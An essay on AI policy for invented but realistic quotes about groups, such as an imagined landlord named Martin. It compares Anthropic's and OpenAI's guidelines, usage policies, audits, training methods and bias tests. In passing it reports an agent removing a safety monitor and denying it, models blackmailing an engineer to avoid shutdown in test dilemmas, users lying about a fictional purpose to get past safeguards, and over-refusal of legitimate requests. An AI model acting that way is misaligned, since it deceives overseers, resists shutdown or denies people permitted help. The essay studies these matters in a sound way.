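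Whether the two passages conflict depends on when a text becomes a deceptive artifact. If a text is deceptive whenever it would mislead someone who found it alone, Martin's quote would be forbidden, but so would a lot of realistic dialogue in novels. If it becomes deceptive when someone presents it as real, the user does the deceiving. The second reading better fits the constitution, which defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Unlike the readers of a leaflet, a novel's readers have agreed to read about invented people.

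Even on the second reading, Claude could still be at fault, because it should not knowingly help someone else deceive. A user who writes "make it look as if a reporter got this" has told Claude that he intends to deceive. The original landlord request only hints at this, so Claude has to estimate the likely harm. The constitution lists several considerations for doing so, and most favour helping.

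| Consideration | Applied to Martin's quote |
|---|---|
| How likely harm is | Uncertain, since many people who ask are writing fiction or training material |
| How much difference Claude makes | Very little, since anyone can write two contemptuous sentences |
| How severe the harm is | Low for one leaflet, though a correction may not undo all of it |
| How many people it affects | Potentially many, since it concerns landlords as a group |
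| Whether Claude causes it directly | No, because the user decides to publish |
| Whether those affected consented | Neither the readers nor the landlords did |

The result would change for a different group. An invented confession attributed to a member of a religious minority would be just as easy to write, but it could contribute to violence in a town where people had recently attacked members of that minority.

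Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does without being asked. The user asked for a realistic quote about landlords, but he didn't ask for the landlord to have a name, an age or eleven flats, or to be contemptuous. Claude would have added these details on its own judgement, and could leave them out without refusing any part of the request.

The constitution says that direct harm is usually worse than helping others do harm, and it illustrates this by comparing a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Writing Martin's quote falls somewhere between the two. Claude does not publish the quote, but the user only has to paste it, whereas the burglar still has to learn to pick locks.

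Responsibility also depends on what the user said. If he says Martin is for a novel and then prints him in a leaflet, at least part of the blame shifts to him, because he used a false story to get Claude's help. That reason for blaming the user doesn't apply if he never said what Martin was for. In either case, shifting the blame doesn't help the landlords.

### One reply to a thousand users

Because Claude receives similar messages from many people, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same one and choosing the best single way to respond. Suppose that of 1,000 people who send the landlord request, 700 want it for fiction, teaching or training, 200 are curious about landlords, and 100 plan to publish the quote as real. (These figures are invented.)

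As with requests that users describe as satire, refusing everyone would fail far more people than it stopped. Writing Martin's quote for everyone would give the 100 a usable fake and could leave the 200 with a false idea of landlords. If Claude invents a landlord, says he is invented and offers to look for a survey, it serves the 700 and the 200 well. The 100 can still delete the note saying he is invented, but Claude has given them little they didn't already have.

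The wording of a request affects who is likely to be asking. In the constitution's example, Claude should probably answer a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, but should hesitate over a request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases. Similarly, "write a line for the landlord in my play" would come mostly from people writing plays, whereas "make him sound like a real interview, with a town and a job" would come from a more mixed group.

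This approach leaves a lot to Claude's judgement, as Anthropic intends. Askell and colleagues worry that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, though they accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. In the landlord case, judgement could lead one Claude model to write Martin's quote without a note and another to decline, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken the constitution. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

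### OpenAI's rules before October 2026

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave and assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a rule at the "root" or "system" level. Users can override a "user" rule by asking explicitly, and even hints in the context can override a "guideline".

In the October 2025 version, honesty towards the user was a user-level default, so a user could ask for a made-up speaker without any conflict. The same version allowed a model to write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but not material tailored to exploit the characteristics of a particular individual or demographic group. This restriction depends on who the message is aimed at, regardless of whom it depicts. A leaflet written to play on the fears of elderly tenants could break the rule even if every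 quote in it were genuine. Martin's quote is about a group, but it appears in a leaflet aimed at the general public.

OpenAI's rule on hateful content depends on which group a message depicts. OpenAI (2025) barred its models, at root level, from producing content that demeans protected groups, and listed race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples. Landlords are not on the list. In the Spec's examples, a user who wants an advert for a flatmate with the words "No white people" should get the advert without the exclusion, while a user who wants "No parents" should get the advert as requested. By this standard, landlords are like parents, and a model can be rude about them on request.

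The rule is harder to apply to a group that overlaps with a protected one. A request for a video of a food-stamp recipient shouting at a cashier does not mention race. But if the generator depicts the recipient as a Black woman, as in most of the clips from October 2025, the video may demean people by race, and a filter that checks only the request would not detect this.

The 2025 Spec also had a rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals, but a user could override it. In one example, a short, balding professor asks for jokes about himself and gets them. Martin's quote insults no particular person, so this rule doesn't protect landlords either.

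The 2025 Spec allows more help for a user who has already written the fake. A model should translate, paraphrase or correct the grammar of restricted material that the user pastes in, as long as it adds no new restricted material. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material and could use other tools to do the same. This makes sense for a moderator who needs to read a hateful post in another language. But the added harm isn't always minimal, because a smoother translation of an invented confession could reach people the writer could not have reached alone.

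One of OpenAI's examples nearly addresses invented quotes. A user asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The reply quotes a sentence about Jews and attributes it to an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, but doesn't identify the leaflet. OpenAI approves of the reply because it clearly marks the quotation and criticizes it. Nazi propaganda did describe Jews this way, so the general claim is sound, but the user could not check whether any leaflet contained those exact words. A better example would have named a real document or said that the sentence was typical of such propaganda and not a quotation.

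The 2025 Spec left much of the responsibility for dealing with deception to other parts of the company. OpenAI's usage policies ban scams and spam, but the company says these violations are hard to address through the model's behaviour because they concern how people use content after the model generates it. OpenAI deals with them mainly at the level of the whole system, which can include monitoring for unusual activity. An account that requests 400 invented angry landlords in an afternoon might attract attention, but one that requests a single landlord would not.

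### What changed on 29 October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the spec organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Some of the new guidance applies more directly to the landlord request than the old rules did.

The most relevant change concerns requests that contain an assumption. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should approach questions objectively by default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. "What landlords really think of tenants" assumes that landlords share one opinion and hints that it is a bad one, but it doesn't ask for contempt. A model that answers with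 Martin has guessed what the user wants to hear. If the user had written "give me a contemptuous landlord for my sketch", the request would have specified the perspective.

Honesty now includes being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of. This applies to the general claim, since a model that has seen no survey of landlords doesn't know what most of them think. Under "care", the model should consider the circumstances of the people affected and follow relevant social and professional norms. Journalists are not supposed to invent sources, so a model helping with a news article would have a reason to leave Martin out even if nobody mentioned that rule. The relevant norm is less clear for a campaign leaflet or a post on X, where many people are used to looser standards.

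Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, OpenAI's most general commitments, are unchanged. They include a promise not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, which could cover a campaign with thousands of invented landlords but probably not a single invented quote. Newsroom America reports no change to the rules on hateful content or political persuasion.

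Mowshowitz describes two other additions that could matter in practice. The first is that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A chat model that should not present an invented street interview as real should also not write a prompt that makes a video generator do so. The second is that a model should check with a person who might not stand by their request on reflection. It could point out to a housing charity that a journalist may ask to speak to Martin. If the charity still went ahead, OpenAI's general approach would be to warn people and then respect their choice. That works well for risks to the charity's own reputation, but the choice also affects landlords and readers, who had no say in it.

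His main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers". Several reasons support the same response, so neither the model nor a reader learns which reason would take priority if they conflicted. The older example of a user who asks for reasons to put Christians into camps has the same weakness. The request is hateful, targets a protected group and advocates persecution, so the refusal doesn't show how to handle a request with only one of these features.

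The landlord request would make a more useful example because the values conflict over it. Faithfulness to intent favours writing a convincing quote, and agency favours letting the user decide what to do with it. Honesty and care favour a warning or a different kind of sentence. Mowshowitz's earlier essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists conflicts between rules at the same level among his longer-term worries. Readers would learn more from an example in which the model writes the quote for a playwright, changes it for a leaflet and explains the difference than from another refusal of something obviously terrible.

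OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. A week before the announcement, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Usage policies and the people they protect

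The constitution and the Model Spec describe what a model should do, while usage policies bind customers, and a company can suspend an account that breaks them. The table compares the usage policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had published by the end of 2025. The companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

| Company and date of policy | Impersonation and invented quotes | Realistic images of people | Elections | Satire | Does it reach Martin? |
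|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Bans impersonating real entities, and fake personas used to attribute content falsely | No separate rule | Bans deceptive election content and voter targeting | Not addressed | Yes, as a fake persona; groups are also mentioned |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bans impersonation and deceit | Bans a real person's likeness without consent where it could confuse viewers | Bans political campaigning and election interference | Not addressed | Only through the general ban on deceit |
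| Google, December 2024 | Bans impersonating an individual in order to deceive | Covered by the impersonation rule | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Possible exception for artistic work | Only if someone claims a human wrote the words |
| Meta, April 2025 (Llama 4 models) | Bans impersonating an individual without consent | Covered by the impersonation rule | General ban on disinformation | Not addressed | Only through the general ban on disinformation |
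| xAI, January 2025 | Protects a person's privacy and right of publicity | Bans pornographic likenesses | No specific rule | Not addressed | No specific rule |

The rules on impersonation, consent and likeness protect identifiable people, so they don't cover Martin and wouldn't have covered the invented Filipino schoolboys. Hate-speech rules protect some groups from insults, but they don't cover landlords, and a false quote doesn't have to contain an insult. Most of these policies cover an invented member of a group only if a broad word such as "deceit" or "disinformation" applies.

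Sora had the same gap when OpenAI launched the app in September 2025. It blocked videos of most living public figures and let other people decide who could use their likeness. But users needed no one's permission to make a video of an invented person, such as an angry woman in a supermarket.

Anthropic's policy applies most closely to Martin's case, since a leaflet that quotes him uses a fake persona to attribute words falsely. But the breach happens after the conversation, when the user prints the leaflet. Some of the election rules are too broad and too narrow for this purpose. OpenAI's ban on campaigning could stop a political party from using ChatGPT to write a leaflet full of genuine quotes, but it wouldn't apply to someone who posts Martin's quote out of anger at their own landlord.

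### What models do when people ask

Tests by outside groups suggest that models block fake images of famous people more reliably than invented scenes that name no one. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave 40 prompts about the coming US presidential election to each of four image generators. The generators produced misleading images in 41% of the 160 tests. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, but the four tools together complied with 59% of the prompts describing election fraud, such as ballots in a rubbish bin. Those systems are now obsolete, but the usage policies have a similar gap between named people and scenes that name no one.

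Newer generators made more convincing fakes and did not refuse more often. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked Sora for videos based on 20 false claims that were already circulating. Sora produced videos for 16 of the claims (80%), 11 of them on the first attempt. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots, and another showed US immigration officers detaining a toddler. In December NewsGuard tested Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims, and it made a picture for every one.

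These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't mean that 80% of Sora's ordinary output was misleading. NewsGuard also chose claims it had already shown to be false, whereas a request about landlords contains no such claim for a filter to detect.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated in January 2026 that xAI's Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate is based on a sample of what users generated, so it is a better guide to real use than a set of test prompts. But it covers sexualised images, many of them of real people, and not invented quotes or street interviews.

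In a 2025 study of text generation, Angus Williams and colleagues gave 13 language models 2,200 prompts for the stages of a disinformation campaign about British politics, along with 50 harmless prompts. Most models broadly complied with the harmful requests. The few that refused them also tended to refuse harmless questions about elections (*false refusal*). These models were also more likely to refuse when a prompt took a right-wing perspective. Such a model would fail the symmetry test, because it would invent a landlord for one side but refuse to invent a tenant for the other.

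None of these audits set out to test invented members of a group, though some of their prompts included them. The Moldovan official stands for election officials, and the toddler for migrant families. But the auditors scored whether the model repeated a false claim about an event, not whether it made up a person to represent a group. They also generally counted a refusal as a success. Refusing the landlord request would often be a mistake, and an auditor would have to credit a model that wrote something honest instead.

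## Turning a rule into trained behaviour

A developer could train a model to refuse the landlord request, to write Martin's quote as asked, to write it with a label, or to write something that readers couldn't mistake for a real landlord's words.

### Four policies

A developer could treat whatever the model writes as the user's speech and have the model comply. The user knows what the quote is for, information the model usually lacks, and is responsible for what he publishes. Nobody expects a word processor to check whether quotations are genuine. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) argues more broadly for intellectual freedom, with no idea off limits for discussion unless the model would cause significant harm. Complying also treats landlords and tenants alike. But the main harm falls on readers and landlords, who have no say. The comparison with a word processor is also weak,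 because the model itself writes the contemptuous content.

If the model complies but labels the quote as invented, it still doesn't have to guess anyone's purpose or check any claim. Users who thought they were getting a real quote learn that they weren't, and other users have only one extra line to read. But a user can delete the label before sharing the quote, and even if the label stays, it doesn't address the general claim about landlords.

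Under a policy of *visible invention*, the model makes clear within the work that the content is invented, and offers real evidence beside it. It might write "Imagine a landlord who knows his tenants only as direct debits" and offer to look for a survey. Anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies the word "imagine", and a user who wanted to know about landlords has a way to find out. The main drawback is that the model has to use judgement, so two people with similar requests may get different replies, and an honest writer who needs a realistic line may have to explain why they need it.

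Finally, the model could refuse all realistic fabrications about groups. The case for this is strongest for photorealistic video, where one clip can reach millions and the group has nobody to respond on its behalf. A flat ban is also easy to explain and audit. But it would turn away novelists, teachers and charities training volunteers, who may well be most of the people asking. Fiction in which no landlord, migrant or police officer ever behaves badly would also give a false picture of those groups.

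Making it obvious that an image or quote is invented serves the widest range of people, provided the model doesn't do this for everyone. For example, a novelist shouldn't get the same reply as someone laying out a leaflet.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below uses only what a model can observe in the conversation and in its own draft.

1. **Speaker.** If the words would belong to a real, identifiable person, the model doesn't invent a quote or recording that a stranger would take as genuine. It offers the person's recorded words or an obvious parody. If the speaker is invented, it goes to step 2.
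2. **Realism.** The model considers whether a stranger who saw only the item, without the conversation or a caption, would take it as a record of something real. If not, it writes the item. If so, it goes to step 3.
3. **Stated use.** If the user has described a setting where the audience knows that the speaker is invented, such as a novel or a role-play, the model writes the item realistically, subject to step 5. If the user plans to publish it as fact, or hasn't mentioned a use, the model goes to step 4.
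4. **Dependence on belief.** The model considers whether the item would still make its point if its first line told the audience that it was invented. If so, the model writes it with the invention stated in the work. If not, it offers a real quote, a survey figure or a paraphrase of the user's own notes.
5. **Exposure to harm.** If belief in the item could expose people to violence, or cost them a right or an income, the model doesn't rely on the stated use alone. It keeps the invention visible even in fiction, or leaves out the part that would do the damage.

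Requests about landlords would rarely trigger step 5, but requests about a religious minority facing attacks would. The step also covers fiction that could hurt its readers. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on pre-release tests, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Testers had asked for a scene for a novel in which a caller deceives someone about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story.

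That reasoning alone would also rule out realistic villains in novels, because Martin's lines would work outside a novel too. The phone call differs in the damage it can do, since a voter who believes it may lose her vote, while a reader who believes in Martin thinks somewhat worse of landlords.

The table applies the procedure to six prompts, all of them invented.

| Use | Prompt | What decides it | Reply |
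|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | "Martin tells his brother what he thinks of his tenants. Write the scene for chapter 4." | Readers know that characters are invented | Write the scene in full, without a label |
| Training persona | "Play a landlord who won't fix a boiler, so our volunteers can practise." | The volunteers know they are talking to software | Play him convincingly |
| Campaign post | "Write a landlord quote for our rent-cap post. Make it sound like an interview." | The quote works only if readers believe in him | Offer real quotes, a survey figure or an openly imagined landlord |
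| Classroom exercise | "Write two fake landlord quotes for pupils to tell apart from two real ones." | Pupils know that there are fakes and soon learn which | Write both under the heading "Two of these four quotes are invented", with an answer key |
| Charity appeal | "Write a letter from Sarah, evicted with two children. We can't name our real clients." | Donors would give because they believed Sarah existed | Ask for case notes and write a composite whose first line explains that Sarah stands for several families |
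| News illustration | "Make a photo of people on food stamps shouting at a cashier, for our article on late payments." | Readers take news photographs as records, and a false one could cost the group support | Offer a chart of the delays or a search for a real photograph |

The charity has the best excuse for invention, because its clients need privacy, its message is probably true, and the invention would help the group it depicts. But privacy only justifies changing Sarah's name, and a composite from case notes can do that while describing things that happened. If the charity has no notes, the letter could begin "Imagine a mother called Sarah".

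In the news article, a drawing would no longer be mistaken for a record of real events, but it would still show people on food stamps as aggressive. An article about late payments gives no reason to do that.

### A bad reply and a good one

The landlord request itself mentions no use. It says only, "Write a realistic quote showing what landlords really think of tenants." A bad reply (invented, like the good one after it) would be:

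> "I don't have tenants, I have direct debits. If one complains, I find another." – Martin, 58, who owns eleven flats

This quote is fictional, but it captures how many landlords feel.

The note vouches for the general claim without evidence, and the user never asked for Martin's age or his flats. A refusal with a paragraph about stereotypes would be a bad reply too, since the user may be writing a play. A better one would be:

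> I don't know how many landlords think this way, so this one is imaginary. He has never learned his tenants' names and knows them only as direct debits. If he's for a story or a role-play, I can write a full scene. If you want to show what real landlords think, I can look for a survey or landlords who have spoken on the record.

The description has no quotation marks, so it gives the user no ready-made quote to paste into a leaflet. He gets something at once and can get the rest with a short answer. This is still less than he asked for, and a playwright would have to send a second message.

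### Training methods from 2022 to 2025

The quickest way to introduce such a rule is to put it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the standard prompt on Claude.ai raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%. It also raised refusals of legitimate requests from zero to 0.34%. But companies that build on the model can write a different prompt, so developers also try to train the behaviour into the model.

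Anthropic researchers introduced *constitutional AI* in 2022. In its first stage, a model drafts an answer to a difficult request, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. With the principle "Do not present invented people as evidence about a group", the first draft might include Martin, an invented person, and the rewrite might begin with "Imagine". In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits the principles better. The developer uses those choices to train a scoring model, which then guides reinforcement learning, making high-scoring behaviour more likely.

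OpenAI's 2024 method, *deliberative alignment*, trains a model to reason about the written policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The developer gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model discards examples with unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so the model has to learn what the policy contains.

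Deliberative alignment originally taught a model either to comply or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this can work badly when a user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a compound used in fireworks when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details. A model with only those two options might likewise write Martin for a user who asked for "a landlord's perspective" but refuse one who asked what landlords "really think".

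OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to judge its own output more than the user's intent. The model can answer directly, give a limited answer that stays within the policy (a *safe completion*), or refuse with a reason and an alternative. During reinforcement learning, one score from 0 to 1 measures how helpful the answer is (h) and another measures how well it follows the policy (s). The reward is their product:

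r = h × s

An answer can help indirectly by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a user wants a quote from a landlord for a leaflet, and the graders give these invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's quote as requested | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Visible invention and an offer of evidence | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

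In the leaflet, visible invention earns a much higher reward than Martin's quote. For a novelist, the quote would be safe and might score 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, while an imaginary landlord without a voice might score only 0.40. The same formula can therefore teach the model to treat the two users differently. But the result depends heavily on how much the safety grader penalises a small deception. If it gave Martin's quote in the leaflet more than about 0.74 for safety, the quote would earn the higher reward and the model would learn to write it.

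To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. The two were about equally safe, at 0.90 and 0.87 out of 1. In automated grading of two released models, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differed in much more than safety training.

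These results may not carry over to invented quotes. The automated tests covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and private information. With instructions for a weapon, most of the danger is in the details, so the model can explain the general idea without them. Martin's quote is two sentences long and has no dangerous details to remove. The equivalent of a safe completion is to change how the audience understands those sentences, and the graders would have to learn to recognise that change.

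*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for turning bare refusals into explanations with constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. A developer who chose to ban realistic fabrications about groups could use something similar, so that a refused user would at least learn where to find a survey.

### Teaching the reasons in 2026

Anthropic's constitution plays a crucial role in training, according to Askell and colleagues. Joe Carlsmith, one of its lead authors, said in a talk at Yale in March 2026 that such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than as instructions for the model to read. Speaking for himself, he also argued against relying on strict rules, because a model that follows somebody's attempt to systematise common sense can behave worse than one that uses the common sense it already has.

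That warning applies to the five steps above, since a model that followed them mechanically might question a poet about his intended audience. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) supports writing them down anyway, because a model rarely knows a user's full situation and specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable. OpenAI illustrates many of its rules with a difficult prompt, a good reply and a bad one, chosen to show where the boundary is. A developer could use the five steps to grade answers and choose examples, but train the model mainly on the reasons behind the steps.

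There is some evidence that training works better when the examples include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied models that misbehaved in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers instead generated examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

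A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user had the dilemma and the model gave advice, produced an equally large improvement. To create this set, Claude wrote a difficult situation based on one section of the constitution, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. Models trained on answers without the final rewrite misbehaved 19% of the time.

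A developer could adapt this method for invented examples. In one conversation, a charity worker whose clients are afraid to speak might ask whether it would be so bad to make one up. The AI would explain what donors would be relying on, why the clients' fear is a real obstacle, and how an honest composite could protect them. It is unknown whether this would change how a model answers the landlord request, because Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and sabotage.

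They also found that training on situations very like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on other measures. A developer who plans to test a model on landlords and tenants should therefore leave both out of the training data. Otherwise the model might handle requests about landlords correctly but still invent a contemptuous nurse to show what nurses are really like. OpenAI warns of a related failure, where a model gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, it might learn to write "imagine" whenever a request mentions a group, which would make its fiction worse.

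The wording of a principle can also cause false refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. Under one of these, Claude doesn't produce rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". Taken literally, this would rule out an honest campaign leaflet as well as a fake one. Anthropic revises these traits regularly, and its 2026 election tests classify writing campaign content as a legitimate request.

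### Testing both sides

To measure political bias, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as an essay supporting Republican health policy and one supporting Democratic health policy. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Mythos 5.1 reached 98.3% in September 2026 and refused 2.1% of the prompts.

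A similar test for illustrative fabrications could use 60 pairs of groups, such as landlords and tenants, police officers and protesters, or oil executives and climate activists. For each pair, the developer would write the six kinds of request in the table above and a seventh with no stated use, giving 420 pairs of prompts. Before running the model, reviewers would record what a correct answer to each prompt should do.

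The developer would then measure two error rates. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines. False compliance means fulfilling a request that the model should decline or change under the rules, such as writing Martin for the campaign post. The developer should also record legitimate requests that the model handles badly, for example by interrupting a novel with disclaimers.

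In an invented example, a model treats the two groups in a pair differently in 32 of 420 cases. It is stricter about the fake that would hurt the left-wing cause in 24 of them, and about the other fake in 8. If the model had no political preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000, so the developer should look for a bias. An average across all pairs could easily hide this imbalance, because the model treats the groups alike in 92% of cases.

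Some differences in treatment are legitimate. Under step 5, the model should be more careful with a group facing violence than with oil executives. Reviewers therefore need to decide which pairs should receive equal treatment before they see the results. Otherwise, they could explain away almost any bias as a difference in exposure.

The wording of the prompts should also vary. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but less objective on emotional ones, and strongly charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity most. A model might therefore handle neutral requests such as "what landlords think" equally well for both sides, but fail when one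 side's request calls landlords parasites.

Even-handedness isn't enough, because a model could be even-handed by writing convincing fakes about every group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than its predecessor but did worse in long conversations about influence operations (covert campaigns to manipulate opinion).

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a separate test of false compliance and false refusal, with 300 harmful requests, such as generating election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. In September, Mythos 5.1 failed on one harmful request and refused none of the legitimate ones. Scores this high suggest that most of the prompts are easy to tell apart, whereas the landlord request could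 come from a user with harmful or legitimate aims.

A rule is harder to follow over a long conversation. Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in about 90% of simulated election conversations in which a user tried to lead it towards something harmful. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A test of the landlord rule should therefore include a user who starts by asking for help with a novel, then asks for the villain's best line by itself, and then asks for a name, a town and a job to be added to it.

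Graders make mistakes too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In the landlord test, a grader like this would approve a thoughtful paragraph about housing when a novelist had asked for a scene. Human reviewers should check a sample of the answers, especially those that decline part of a request.

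### What an error rate means for users

Small error rates can affect many people when most requests are legitimate. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for realistic quotes about groups, and 5% of them (an invented figure) are meant to deceive someone. Then 500 are deceptive and 9,500 are legitimate. The table shows what happens if the model refuses every request it judges to be deceptive.

| False refusal rate | False compliance rate | Legitimate users refused | Deceptive requests stopped | Legitimate share of all refusals |
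|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (refuses everyone) | 0% | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 20% | 95 | 400 | 19% |
| 0% (refuses no one) | 100% | 0 | 0 | – |

If 500 of 10,000 users intend to deceive, a model that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of user would refuse as many honest people as deceivers, 475 of each. Reducing false refusals to 1% of honest users would spare 380 of those honest people, though it might let 75 more deceivers through.

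The true share of deceptive requests could be far below 5%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If all the rule-breaking conversations were about elections, they made up roughly 0.4% of election conversations. At that rate, 10,000 requests would include 40 deceptive ones, and a model that wrongly judged 5% of each group would refuse 498 honest users to stop 38 deceivers, or about 13 honest users for each deceiver.

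Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse remained rare, although more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. Anthropic could count only the violations it recognised. Conversations about elections also include many questions about how to register, so people who ask for a realistic quote from an invented person are probably more likely to mean harm than people who discuss elections in general.

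Deceivers who are refused can still write the two sentences themselves. If four in five did, the model with 5% error rates would prevent 95 fakes while refusing 475 honest users. That would be worthwhile only if the average fake did at least five times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal.

The same mistakes do less harm if the model responds with something visibly invented instead of refusing. A novelist whom the model mistakes for a campaigner gets an imaginary landlord and an offer to write the full scene, so she only has to send one more message. If that is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the 475 errors do as much harm as about 48 refusals, and accepting them to prevent 95 fakes seems more reasonable.

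In more dangerous fields, developers sometimes deliberately refuse legitimate requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its biology filters had a safety margin, so they blocked requests even when these were almost certainly harmless and passed them to a less capable model. The company later narrowed the margin. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this cut blocks by about 85%. A wide margin is easier to justify when one mistake could help someone make a biological weapon. Applying one to invented landlord quotes would inconvenience many writers to prevent text that anyone could write themselves.

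### Lies, open models and political truth

Users could get around this procedure by lying about their purpose. If all 500 deceivers learned to say "it's for a novel", a model following the procedure would write a convincing landlord for each of them, and they could copy his lines out of the scene. Testers saw this weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as a violent extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise.

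The procedure doesn't solve this problem for landlords, but it limits the damage for groups in greater danger, because step 5 stops the model from relying on the stated use alone. Many people who make these items also don't think they are deceiving anyone. The anonymous maker of the Filipino schoolboy video believed it expressed what real students thought. Someone like that has less reason to pretend the item is for a novel, and might accept a real student's words if the model found some.

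Another objection is that a refused user will switch to an open model, which people can download and run without the developer's controls. These models can easily write two contemptuous sentences. It is hard to know how many people would switch, but the possibility reduces the benefit of refusing and is a good argument against a flat ban. It is a weaker argument against visible invention, since a user who has received an imaginary landlord and two real quotes has less reason to leave. It also doesn't oblige a developer to produce the fake. With video, the best commercial generators may still be more convincing than the free ones, so a refusal could make the fake less convincing.

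The most serious objection is that if a model decides which messages about landlords, migrants or the police may include a vivid example, its developer gains influence over public argument. Fortune (2025) described the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI" as part of an increasingly ideological fight over how models discuss politics. OpenAI has a similar worry about its own power, and argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society.

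The procedure avoids most of this because the model doesn't have to judge whether the general claim is true. The test is whether the audience would mistake Martin for a real person and whether the point depends on that mistake. The model would therefore decline to present him as an interviewee in a campaign post even if a survey showed that 80% of landlords agreed with him, and it would write him as a character in a novel even if none did. It would treat a landlords' association the same way if the association asked for an invented tenant who wrecks flats.

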